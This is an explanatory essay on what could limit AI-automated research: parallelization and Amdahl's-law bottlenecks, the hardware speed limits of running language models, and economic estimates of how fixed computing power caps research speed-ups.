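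Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard models of research have the same gap. They assume that technology can advance at any speed, given enough researchers. His example is a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

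Trammell adds another ingredient, parallelization technology, meaning anything that lets researchers divide up work, do the pieces at the same time and recombine them. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. A simulator of the robot factory accurate enough for parallel testing would be another. The pace of research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the capacity to use them in parallel.

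The effect of automating research depends on how quickly that capacity grows. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual predictions of explosive growth hold. If it grows more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential progress, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

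Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, a constant from 2021 doesn't reflect a limit that appears only when researchers become abundant. Erdil's estimate could therefore be too high for the period after AGI, as well as too low.

### The case for Erdil's inference

The best argument in Erdil's favour is that he used the observed growth of a real industry. Its revenue already reflected the time lost to training runs, chip deliveries, hiring and sales, including delays that a theorist would not think to model. Computers had done arithmetic vastly faster than people for decades, and companies could buy as many as they could afford, yet AI software revenue was growing by only about 20% a year. An enormous gain in one step had left the whole process at roughly a human pace, as Amdahl's law would predict if the other steps stayed slow.

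This supports the conclusion that something in the AI industry was slow in 2021, which is more modest than Erdil's conclusion. Anyone who expects AI to improve thousands of times faster than it did then has to say which slow steps will disappear.

Steve Newman made this demand of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research by factors that eventually reach 2,000. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he argued that speedups this large require nearly every detail of research to accelerate, including cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs. He later gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them, somewhat better at 40 and no help with the last ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work and limit the total speedup to a factor of 100.

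Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scenario's advanced AI systems would match the best people at every step and work 30 times faster. They would therefore be 30 times faster even on the ten hardest activities, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. He also asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running at a thousand times human speed. He expected pure mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster, because it needs no experiments. In his view, an argument for a limit on AI research has to be about computing power, because automation would leave no slow human step.

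Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law rested largely on a misunderstanding of how capable the systems in the scenario were meant to be. He still thought that, for some time, AI would be too bad at some tasks for speed to help. For instance, a large number of very fast agents might not be worth much if they choose bad experiments. The disagreement is then about how long AI will take to become capable at everything, rather than how fast capable AI could work. Greenblatt's answer is convincing about thinking, but it doesn't settle how much experiments would limit the speedup.

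A commenter reversed Newman's argument in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, arguing that human research must have slow steps too and AI might be good at exactly those, so progress could be faster than expected. Newman replied that the slowest remaining step still limits the overall speed, however much the others improve. He is correct about the total speed-up, but the objection somewhat weakens Erdil's comparison. Humanity's constant also includes slow steps, such as the two decades it takes to raise and educate a worker. The ratio therefore compares two systems that each have their own bottleneck, and either bottleneck could disappear once AGI arrives.

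The share of work that stays slow may also shrink. If it starts at 5% and halves every year, Amdahl's limit rises from 20 to 160 in three years. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a model to show that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the opposite case, in which productivity soars on automated tasks but the share that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, and growth slows as people become the limit. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold research back. They also found no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would limit progress.

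### What would settle it

The most useful missing data are the share of calendar time in AI development that each activity takes and how much AI has sped each one up. Amdahl's formula would then give the limit. Newman suggests tracking what percentage of research tasks AI accelerates by 1.1, 1.5 and 2 times, and whether the range of those tasks keeps widening. He knew of no serious attempt even to list the activities involved.

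Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. The split is changing quickly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but we can't tell from the growth alone how large it is now.

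To test whether Erdil's constant reflected the pace of human research, someone would need to recalculate it every year, with fixed definitions of revenue and investment, and see whether it rises as AI does more of the research. The yearly values could also be used to estimate B from AI's own history. Replacing revenue with a direct measure of technical progress, such as the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, would prevent prices and adoption from affecting the result.

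None of this would reveal a limit that appears only when AI researchers are plentiful. To look for such a limit, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The experimenters could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and see how much that size increases. A related approach is to work out which past improvements to the same small model depended on earlier discoveries, since researchers could have found the others in parallel.

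## How fast can an AI model be run?

Three years after *Hyperbolic takeoff*, as a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, Erdil calculated how fast ordinary AI chips can run a language model and what that speed costs (*Inference Economics of Language Models*, 2025). Both depend more on how quickly the chips can move data than on how quickly they do arithmetic.

### One token at a time

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. Each run of the procedure, or pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and starts another pass. A model can process a whole prompt at once because all its tokens are already there. But each token of an answer depends on the tokens before it, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, one after another.

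Every pass uses the weights of every layer. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, keeps them in 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory beside the processor, which itself has room for only about 50 megabytes. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so by the time the processor reaches the last layer, it no longer holds the weights of the first. It has to fetch all the weights again for the next token.

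This gives a lower bound on the time per token:

time per token ≥ bytes read / memory bandwidth + communication delay

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the memory can deliver each second, and the communication delay is the time chips spend waiting for each other's results. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, gives an example that leaves out communication. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes (TB) per second, so reading weights that fill its 80 GB of memory takes 24 milliseconds, which allows about 42 tokens per second. The arithmetic for the same weights would take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

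Those 42 tokens per second are the limit for one H100 whose memory is full, and other setups can be faster. A model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes up 16 GB and could produce about 200 tokens per second on the same chip. Many recent models also divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token, so the chip has fewer bytes to read.

### Adding chips

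Several chips can read different parts of a model at the same time. If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer, reading takes an eighth as long. But each chip then has only part of the result, and the chips have to exchange and combine their parts before the next step can begin. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. In the simpler of his two mathematical models, each exchange among N chips takes about 2 microseconds × (√N − 1).

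Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, so each token needs 320 exchanges. The table gives rounded speeds for this model, calculated with Erdil's formula.

| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 ms | 0.3 ms | 45 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 160 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12 ms | 80 |

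The speed peaks at 26 chips, and each additional chip slows the model. The last two rows somewhat understate the speed, because engineers would connect hundreds of chips in a layout where delays grow more slowly. Epoch AI explains that without communication delay, developers could keep quadrupling a model's speed by doubling what they spend on each token.

Erdil derives two rules of thumb from the same formula. A model's top speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. It also rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. The first rule fits measurements of Google's PaLM models well. Versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two.

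Better chips have therefore raised the top speed slowly. Erdil's fuller model includes the time it takes to start each operation and each exchange. It gives Llama 3 70B a maximum of 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 and 152 on the H100, which came two generations later.

### Getting more from each reading

Reading the weights takes most of the time and arithmetic takes very little, so developers try to do more work with each read. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. The large model can do this because it already has all the tokens, as it does when it processes a prompt.

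The software keeps a guessed token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The resulting text follows exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone, so quality is not reduced.

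Suppose the large model accepts each guess with a probability of 0.8, and the small model guesses five tokens per round, taking a tenth of the large model's time for each. By Erdil's formula, a round yields 3.4 tokens on average and takes as long as 1.5 passes of the large model, so text is generated about 2.2 times faster. Guessing more tokens per round adds little, because all guesses after the first rejected one are discarded. Even with unlimited guesses, a round would yield only five tokens on average. Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, and estimates that at 0.8 the technique doubles the speed of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 at about the same cost.

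Batching reads the weights once to write the next token for many users. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can serve about 300 users at once before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, so each token costs far less. But the chips must also read a separate stored record of each user's text, which can't be shared across the batch. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates that for Llama 3.1 405B, this record takes up almost 16 GB for a text of 64,000 tokens. With 32 such users, their records together take up more memory than the model itself.

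Batching also weakens the advantage of mixture-of-experts models. If each token uses an eighth of the experts, the chips read only that eighth for each token when serving a single user. For a batch of 16 users, whose tokens may need different experts, the chips read about 88% of the experts on average.

Companies therefore have to choose between fast tokens and cheap ones. Erdil puts the top speed of Llama 3.1 405B at 122 tokens per second, on 48 H100s. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a single user would pay about $220 per million tokens at that speed. At half the speed, with 58 users sharing eight chips, the price falls to $1.31 per million.

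Slowing a model slightly from its top speed improves efficiency much more than this comparison suggests. Davies and colleagues find that lowering Llama 3 70B's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user lets the same system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. Newer hardware helps most at high speeds. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please*, Nvidia's GB300 system produces 20 times as many tokens as H100s when each user receives 40 tokens per second, and 100 times as many when each receives 120.

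### How far known hardware could go

Davies and colleagues at Nvidia's research division built a model called LIMINAL to find the speed limits of current and planned hardware. It takes the time for arithmetic or for reading memory, whichever is longer, and adds the delays between chips. It leaves out software overhead and assumes the memory always delivers data at full speed, so its results are upper limits on the speed of each design.

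LIMINAL puts the maximum speed of Llama 3.1 405B at 776 tokens per second on 128 chips that each read 4 TB per second. Reading the weights takes roughly 0.8 milliseconds per token. The chips also exchange data three times in each of the model's 126 layers, which adds almost 0.6 milliseconds at 1.5 microseconds per exchange. Infinitely fast memory would therefore raise the speed only to about 1,760 tokens per second.

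Erdil's maximum for the same model is less than a sixth of this, even though he includes speculative decoding. He assumed the delays of Nvidia's existing communication software, which takes at least 6.8 microseconds per exchange, while Davies and colleagues assumed delays demonstrated on specialized hardware. Much of the gap therefore comes from differences in engineering.

The paper concludes that hardware can easily reach 2,000 tokens per second per user, but that 10,000 or more needs smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms. *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides by Sankaralingam, who co-wrote the paper, claims that established technology can easily reach 5,000, while 50,000 to 100,000 would need new algorithms and more flexible hardware.

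The slides' results only partly support the lower claim. Of the eight models tested on 128 chips, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token, reaches 5,000 tokens per second. Llama 3.1 405B reaches 780. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 reaches 2,400, compared with 661 in the paper, and the slides don't explain the difference. A speed of 5,000 tokens per second therefore seems possible for a model that uses few weights per token, but well beyond established technology for the largest models.

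A critique in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that LIMINAL's baseline of 4 TB per second is too slow because Nvidia's B200 chip reads 8, but a B200 contains two pieces of silicon and LIMINAL models only one. The critique's more serious objection is that LIMINAL gives no margin of error for its predictions.

Some algorithmic changes that would raise the limit already exist. Google's PaLM models run the two main parts of each layer at the same time instead of one after the other, which can halve the number of exchanges. By Erdil's formula, this alone would make a large model up to 59% faster. Models with fewer, wider layers would also be faster, because the number of layers affects speed more than their width does.

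### The fastest services and chips

The quickest way to run a very large model in 2026 is to keep its weights on the processor itself. Cerebras makes chips from whole silicon wafers, each with 44 GB of memory spread among 900,000 processing cores. Cerebras (2026) puts each chip's memory bandwidth at 21,000 TB per second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. A model too large for one wafer runs on several, each holding some of the layers, and only intermediate results move between them.

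In August 2026, OpenAI began offering its GPT-5.6 Sol model on these chips to selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of the standard service. According to Cerebras, the model has the same weights and precision as the standard version.

Sol's 750 tokens per second is far below the limit set by memory bandwidth. One wafer can read its entire memory in about 2 microseconds. Even if Sol filled 25 wafers, reading all of them in turn would take about 50 microseconds, which would allow almost 20,000 tokens per second. The rest of the time must go to arithmetic, moving results within and between wafers, and serving other users. Cerebras has not published a breakdown.

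The Canadian company Taalas builds a model's weights into the circuits of the chip. In February 2026, it presented a chip called HC1 that can run only Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it generates 17,000 tokens per second per user, measured in the company's own laboratory with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas stored each weight in only three or six bits, which made the model's answers somewhat worse.

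The table compares these speeds with others from 2025 and 2026. Cerebras announced the figure for Llama 4 Scout and says the testing service Artificial Analysis verified it. The other sources are Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025), StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* and Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won't remove the biggest bottleneck*.

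| Model | Total weights | Hardware | Tokens per second per user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not published | Cerebras | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | not published | Cerebras | over 1,000 | Techzine |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 106 billion | Cerebras | over 2,600 | Cerebras |
| GPT-OSS-120B | about 120 billion | Cerebras, 2025 | about 3,000 | SiliconANGLE |
| GPT-OSS-120B | about 120 billion | Cerebras CS-4, 2026 | over 4,400 | StorageReview |
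| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Nvidia B200 | 353 | Techzine |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Cerebras | 1,981 | Techzine |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Techzine |

Almost all of these figures come from companies that sell the hardware. Cerebras also claims that its CS-4 is up to 30 times faster than systems built on conventional AI chips, but The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* points out that this claim is based on one model and unnamed competitors.

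The Taalas result doesn't contradict Davies and colleagues, since a small model with short texts is one of their routes to 10,000 tokens per second, but a large model running at that speed would contradict them. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports about 12,000 tokens per second for the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1, but that figure comes from a simulation of many linked chips. Bajic planned to have a leading model built into silicon by winter, which would be a much better test.

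When a model is built into a chip, small add-ons can adjust its behaviour, but a new model needs a new chip, which takes Taalas about two months to produce. Leading models have recently gone out of date within months, so such a chip would spend much of its useful life running an outdated model. AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors, nevertheless acquired Taalas for up to $2.9 billion and plans to use the technology alongside its general-purpose chips, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

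### Compared with human thought

There is no good figure for human speed in tokens per second, so the claim, often made about fast models, that they think many times faster than a human depends on which figure is used. Epoch AI mentions 10 tokens per second, which developers once considered fast enough because it matched human reading speed. By that measure, Sol runs at up to 75 times human speed and HC1 at 1,700 times. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces only about 3 tokens per second, which makes Sol more than 200 times faster and HC1 more than 5,000 times faster.

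Thinking is different from both reading and talking. A chess player may reject a move at a glance but need a paragraph to explain why, and people solve many problems without putting the steps into words. But models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a problem takes a person two minutes and a model 10,000 tokens. At 750 tokens per second, the model needs 13 seconds and is nine times as fast as the person. At the speed of the standard service, roughly a fourteenth of that, the model needs about three minutes and is slower than the person.

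The multiple therefore depends on how many tokens a model needs, which varies by task and changes with each new model. It also depends on whether the model's answers are as good as the person's. HC1 would produce text thousands of times faster than a person, but the 8-billion-weight model it runs can't do most expert work at any speed. Timing a person and a model on the same task, and comparing only results of similar quality, is more informative.

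### The case for a much higher ceiling

Gwern, who criticized Erdil's investment figures, argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that present systems are far from the limit. The example is a 70-billion-weight Llama model on Cerebras hardware, which wrote 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to reduce that time and would not be surprised if together they cut it to about 10 milliseconds.

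Some of the ten concern hardware, such as higher clock speeds, better cooling and building the weights into the chip, as Taalas has since done. Others reduce the number of tokens, for example with a larger vocabulary or a programming language designed for AI. The rest include removing layers and writing several short lines of reasoning in parallel instead of one long one. The estimate of 10 milliseconds is a guess that assumes the savings multiply without much loss of quality. Still, tokens per second can understate how much faster AI could become, because a model that needs a tenth of the tokens finishes in a tenth of the time at the same speed.

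Gwern also compares circuits with neurons. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to fire and recover, while a transistor can switch in less than a nanosecond, over a million times faster. This is a good reason to doubt that human speed is a natural limit, but it doesn't mean that AI could think a million times faster, because models use much longer chains of steps. A person can recognize a face in half a second, enough time for only about a hundred neurons to fire in sequence. HC1 takes 59 microseconds to write one token, enough time for tens of thousands of transistors to switch in sequence.

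The speed of light sets a firmer bound. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a signal needs at least 33 nanoseconds to cross a machine 10 metres wide. LIMINAL assumes 378 exchanges per token for Llama 3.1 405B, which would take at least 12.6 microseconds in total and limit the model to about 79,000 tokens per second. The limit would be ten times higher for a machine one metre wide. LIMINAL assumes each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, about 45 times as long as light needs to cross the 10-metre machine.

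A smaller machine is harder to cool. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs up to a quadrillion operations per second, so each operation takes about 0.7 trillionths of a joule at that rate. A model with 405 billion weights needs about 0.6 joules for the arithmetic to write one token, at two operations per weight. Writing 100,000 tokens per second would then take nearly 60 kilowatts, about half the power The Next Web reports for a single CS-4 rack. Moving the data would take additional power.

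A data centre could easily supply that much power, but removing the heat from a machine small enough for even higher speeds would be difficult. More efficient chips would help, and physics allows much more efficient ones. Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy use at room temperature, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit a computer erases. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, an H100 would use more than 200,000 times the minimum.

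These bounds are far above the speed at which any current service runs a large model. If something keeps the speed of AI close to the pace of human growth, as Erdil suggested, the physics of running a single model is unlikely to be the cause.

### When tools take longer than the model

AI agents spend part of their time waiting for other programs when they open web pages, search databases or run tests. A faster model doesn't shorten these waits. Techzine points out that a half-second wait hardly matters today but would be very noticeable if the model wrote thousands of tokens per second.

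Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) describes a speed test on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and building financial models. Sol finished the tasks 5.6 times faster in the new mode than in the standard one, although it can write tokens up to 14 times faster. If it wrote 14 times faster throughout, then by Amdahl's law about 12% of the original time went to work other than writing tokens, and even an infinitely fast model would finish these tasks only about nine times sooner. Cerebras ran the test itself and doesn't report the average token speed, so the true share could be smaller. It also advertises a nearly sevenfold gain on difficult exam questions, but that test compared Sol with a different model, Claude Fable 5.

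The faster a model writes, the larger the share of a task's time it spends waiting for tools. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and in each one it writes 500 tokens and then waits half a second for a tool. At 54 tokens per second, the writing takes about 185 seconds and the waiting 10. At 750 tokens per second, the writing takes 13 seconds, so the whole task is more than eight times faster. Raising the speed another 23-fold, to 17,000 tokens per second, only shortens the task from 23 seconds to a little under 11.

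The tools take longer than the model once the model's speed exceeds a threshold equal to the number of tokens per step divided by the wait for the tools. In this example the threshold is 500 divided by 0.5, or 1,000 tokens per second, which several services in the table above already reach. If each step instead ends with a software test that takes a minute, the threshold falls to about 8 tokens per second, which even the slowest service in the table far exceeds. Developers can raise the threshold by making their tools faster or by splitting tests across many machines. They have less influence over waits that depend on someone else's website or on a person who must approve the next step.

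## How much do faster AI researchers speed up research when computing power is fixed?

An AI system doing research on AI often has to wait for experiments. A typical experiment trains a small model with some change to the method and checks whether the change helped. This takes computing power, and experiments already use most of what developers set aside for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) about what might hold back automated research, computing power came up in 11 interviews and training data in 5. Some interviewees saw computing power as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive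 growth.

If a developer's AI researchers become a thousand times faster or more numerous but its chips stay the same, the gain in research speed depends on how far better thinking can make up for the experiments it lacks the chips to run.

### A formula with a ceiling

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. For two inputs that can partly replace each other, economists often use the constant elasticity of substitution function:

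Y = [α·T^ρ + (1 − α)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of AI software progress, T is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and C is the computing power for experiments, all as multiples of today's level. The weight α is the importance of thinking relative to computing. The parameter ρ, which is unrelated to the ρ in Erdil's model of gradual automation, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, either input can fully replace the other. At ρ = 0, the function becomes T^α·C^(1−α), and below 0, the scarcer input limits how much the other can help. Many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

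Now keep computing power at today's level, so that C = 1, and let thinking grow without limit. If ρ is negative, T^ρ shrinks towards zero. Only the second term remains, and the pace of progress cannot rise above

(1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make AI software improve only 32 times faster than today. The table gives the speed-up for other values of ρ, again with equal weights.

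| ρ | σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

A small change in ρ greatly changes the maximum speed-up but barely changes the speed-up from the first tenfold increase in thinking. These speed-ups are relative to today's pace of AI software progress, so they are not comparable with Erdil's factor of ten to a hundred, which he measured against the growth of civilisation.

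The ceiling also depends on the weight given to each input, which equals that input's share of today's spending if companies spend their research money efficiently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the weight on thinking at 0.7, roughly labour's share of research spending in general, though its formula has no ceiling. AI developers spend relatively more on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At ρ = −0.2, a weight of 0.7 on thinking gives a ceiling of about 410, and a weight of one third gives less than 8.

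Epoch AI cited an estimate by Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, and argued that an elasticity this low in AI research would end any software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson reconstructs this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which means progress could become at most about six times faster. Other estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to maximum speed-ups of 2 to 100 times.

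### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected yearly figures on staff, wages, computing power and the rental price of chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The data cover 27 company-years from 2014 to 2024.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with computing will buy much more of it per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same ratio. The elasticity σ is the percentage rise in computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

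Computing became much cheaper over the decade, and the companies' use of it per employee rose by even more. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a σ of 2.58. Because that is far above 1, thinking could replace computing, and fixed computing power would put no ceiling on the speed of research.

They then tried a second version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if nothing else could take their place. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their equations don't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would not speed up progress.

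The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Most companies' research computing figures were unavailable, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimate of 90% for experiments, also for OpenAI in 2024, implies that research used nine times as much computing as training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would. The second version is especially vulnerable because the assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make that version's result badly wrong.

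Their result for the first version is also fragile. When they calculated the price of computing differently, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, and with equal weights it would mean a ceiling of about 330. The margin of error includes 1, however, so there may be no ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, describes their findings as inconclusive.

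### What an experiment would have to measure

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Whitfill and Anson Ho propose tests such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

Their own rough estimate shows that a shortage of computing could prevent acceleration even without a ceiling. It assumes ρ = 0, with a weight of two thirds on computing. By their figures, software efficiency roughly tripled each year while computing power grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Doubling both computing and thinking therefore yields a little less than one doubling of efficiency, and doubling thinking alone yields about a third of a doubling. Each round of software improvement would then add too few AI researchers to sustain the pace, and progress would slow.

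Measuring ρ is harder than measuring the weights. Under the formula with equal weights, doubling a company's research staff would speed up progress by 37% at ρ = −0.5, by 40% at ρ = −0.2 and by 41% at ρ = 0. No realistic trial could distinguish these results, yet adding more researchers could speed up progress at most fourfold if ρ is −0.5, and without limit if ρ is 0.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests replacing human staff with AI agents in such trials, which would be cheaper and allow much larger changes. With a hundred times as much thinking, the formula gives speed-ups of 3.3, 6 and 10 for the same three values of ρ, and a careful trial might detect the difference. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Their answers would help in estimating the weights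 but would be little help in estimating ρ.

### Cheaper experiments

Davidson thinks that economic estimates overstate the bottleneck. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas millions of AI researchers would change it by several orders of magnitude. The formula has never been tested over such a range. The estimates also compare workforces that differ in size rather than ability. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

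Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be close to 0. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but later invent methods of production that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson expects very fast AI researchers to make this adjustment in days or weeks instead of decades. That seems too optimistic if finding the new methods takes many experiments.

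The strongest argument against a fixed ceiling is that research depends on experiments, and the computing each one needs can fall. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so C in the formula doubles and the ceiling doubles with it. If experiments came to need a tenth as much computing, the ceiling of 32 would rise to 320. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition has fallen about threefold a year, and cites an estimate of sixfold for recent models. Companies achieved these gains while also adding chips quickly, so the rate might be lower with a fixed supply.

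Whether the ceiling rises this way depends on how large researchers' experiments need to be. Better algorithms also go into the largest models, so the number of experiments that can be run at the scale of those models stays the same. If only those experiments count, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu, the ceiling doesn't rise when small experiments take less compute.

Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of frontier-size experiments the world could run fell. It fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives growth rates that roughly agree with this, at four to five times a year for training runs and 3.3 times for chips. The continued improvement is good evidence that progress doesn't need a constant supply of huge experiments. It is weaker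 evidence that such experiments don't matter, because the number of researchers rose rapidly over the same period and could have made up for the decline in experiments.

Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. If a model a thousandth of the size reliably predicts how the large one will behave, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume the quality of these predictions stays constant. If AI improves them, the ceiling rises even in their second version.

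Some discoveries may be hard to make with small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as models get larger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without certain innovations and extrapolated the results to larger models. They estimated that efficiency rose about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, with changes whose benefit depends on scale contributing a factor of 2,700 and all others a factor of only 2.6. A small experiment could easily make such a scale-dependent change look unimportant. Testing it at several model sizes would reveal the trend, but that uses more computing power, and the trend may not continue.

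There is also a limit to how far AI can reduce the computing power an experiment needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency, so it can improve only twofold. If an experiment has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only one of them, the total can't fall by more than half.

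Davidson's preferred range for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He chose this range by working backwards from his judgements that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. Those judgements draw on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant thinking could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping failed ones early. The figure of about 30 is therefore an informed opinion, not a measurement, and the formula adds no independent support for it. Davidson says that a sceptic could reasonably argue for a lower ceiling.

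Even so, his range implies that a shortage of computing power would matter little in the early stages. With a thousand times as much thinking, progress would be 10 times faster if ρ = −0.2 and 32 times faster if ρ = 0, only a threefold difference. With a million times as much thinking, the difference would be more than fortyfold.

Davidson also argues that AI could improve by several routes, including better software around an existing model, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. This is a fair objection to any formula with a single ρ. But the route that needs the least computing power may also run out of improvements soonest.

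### Tasks that only people can do

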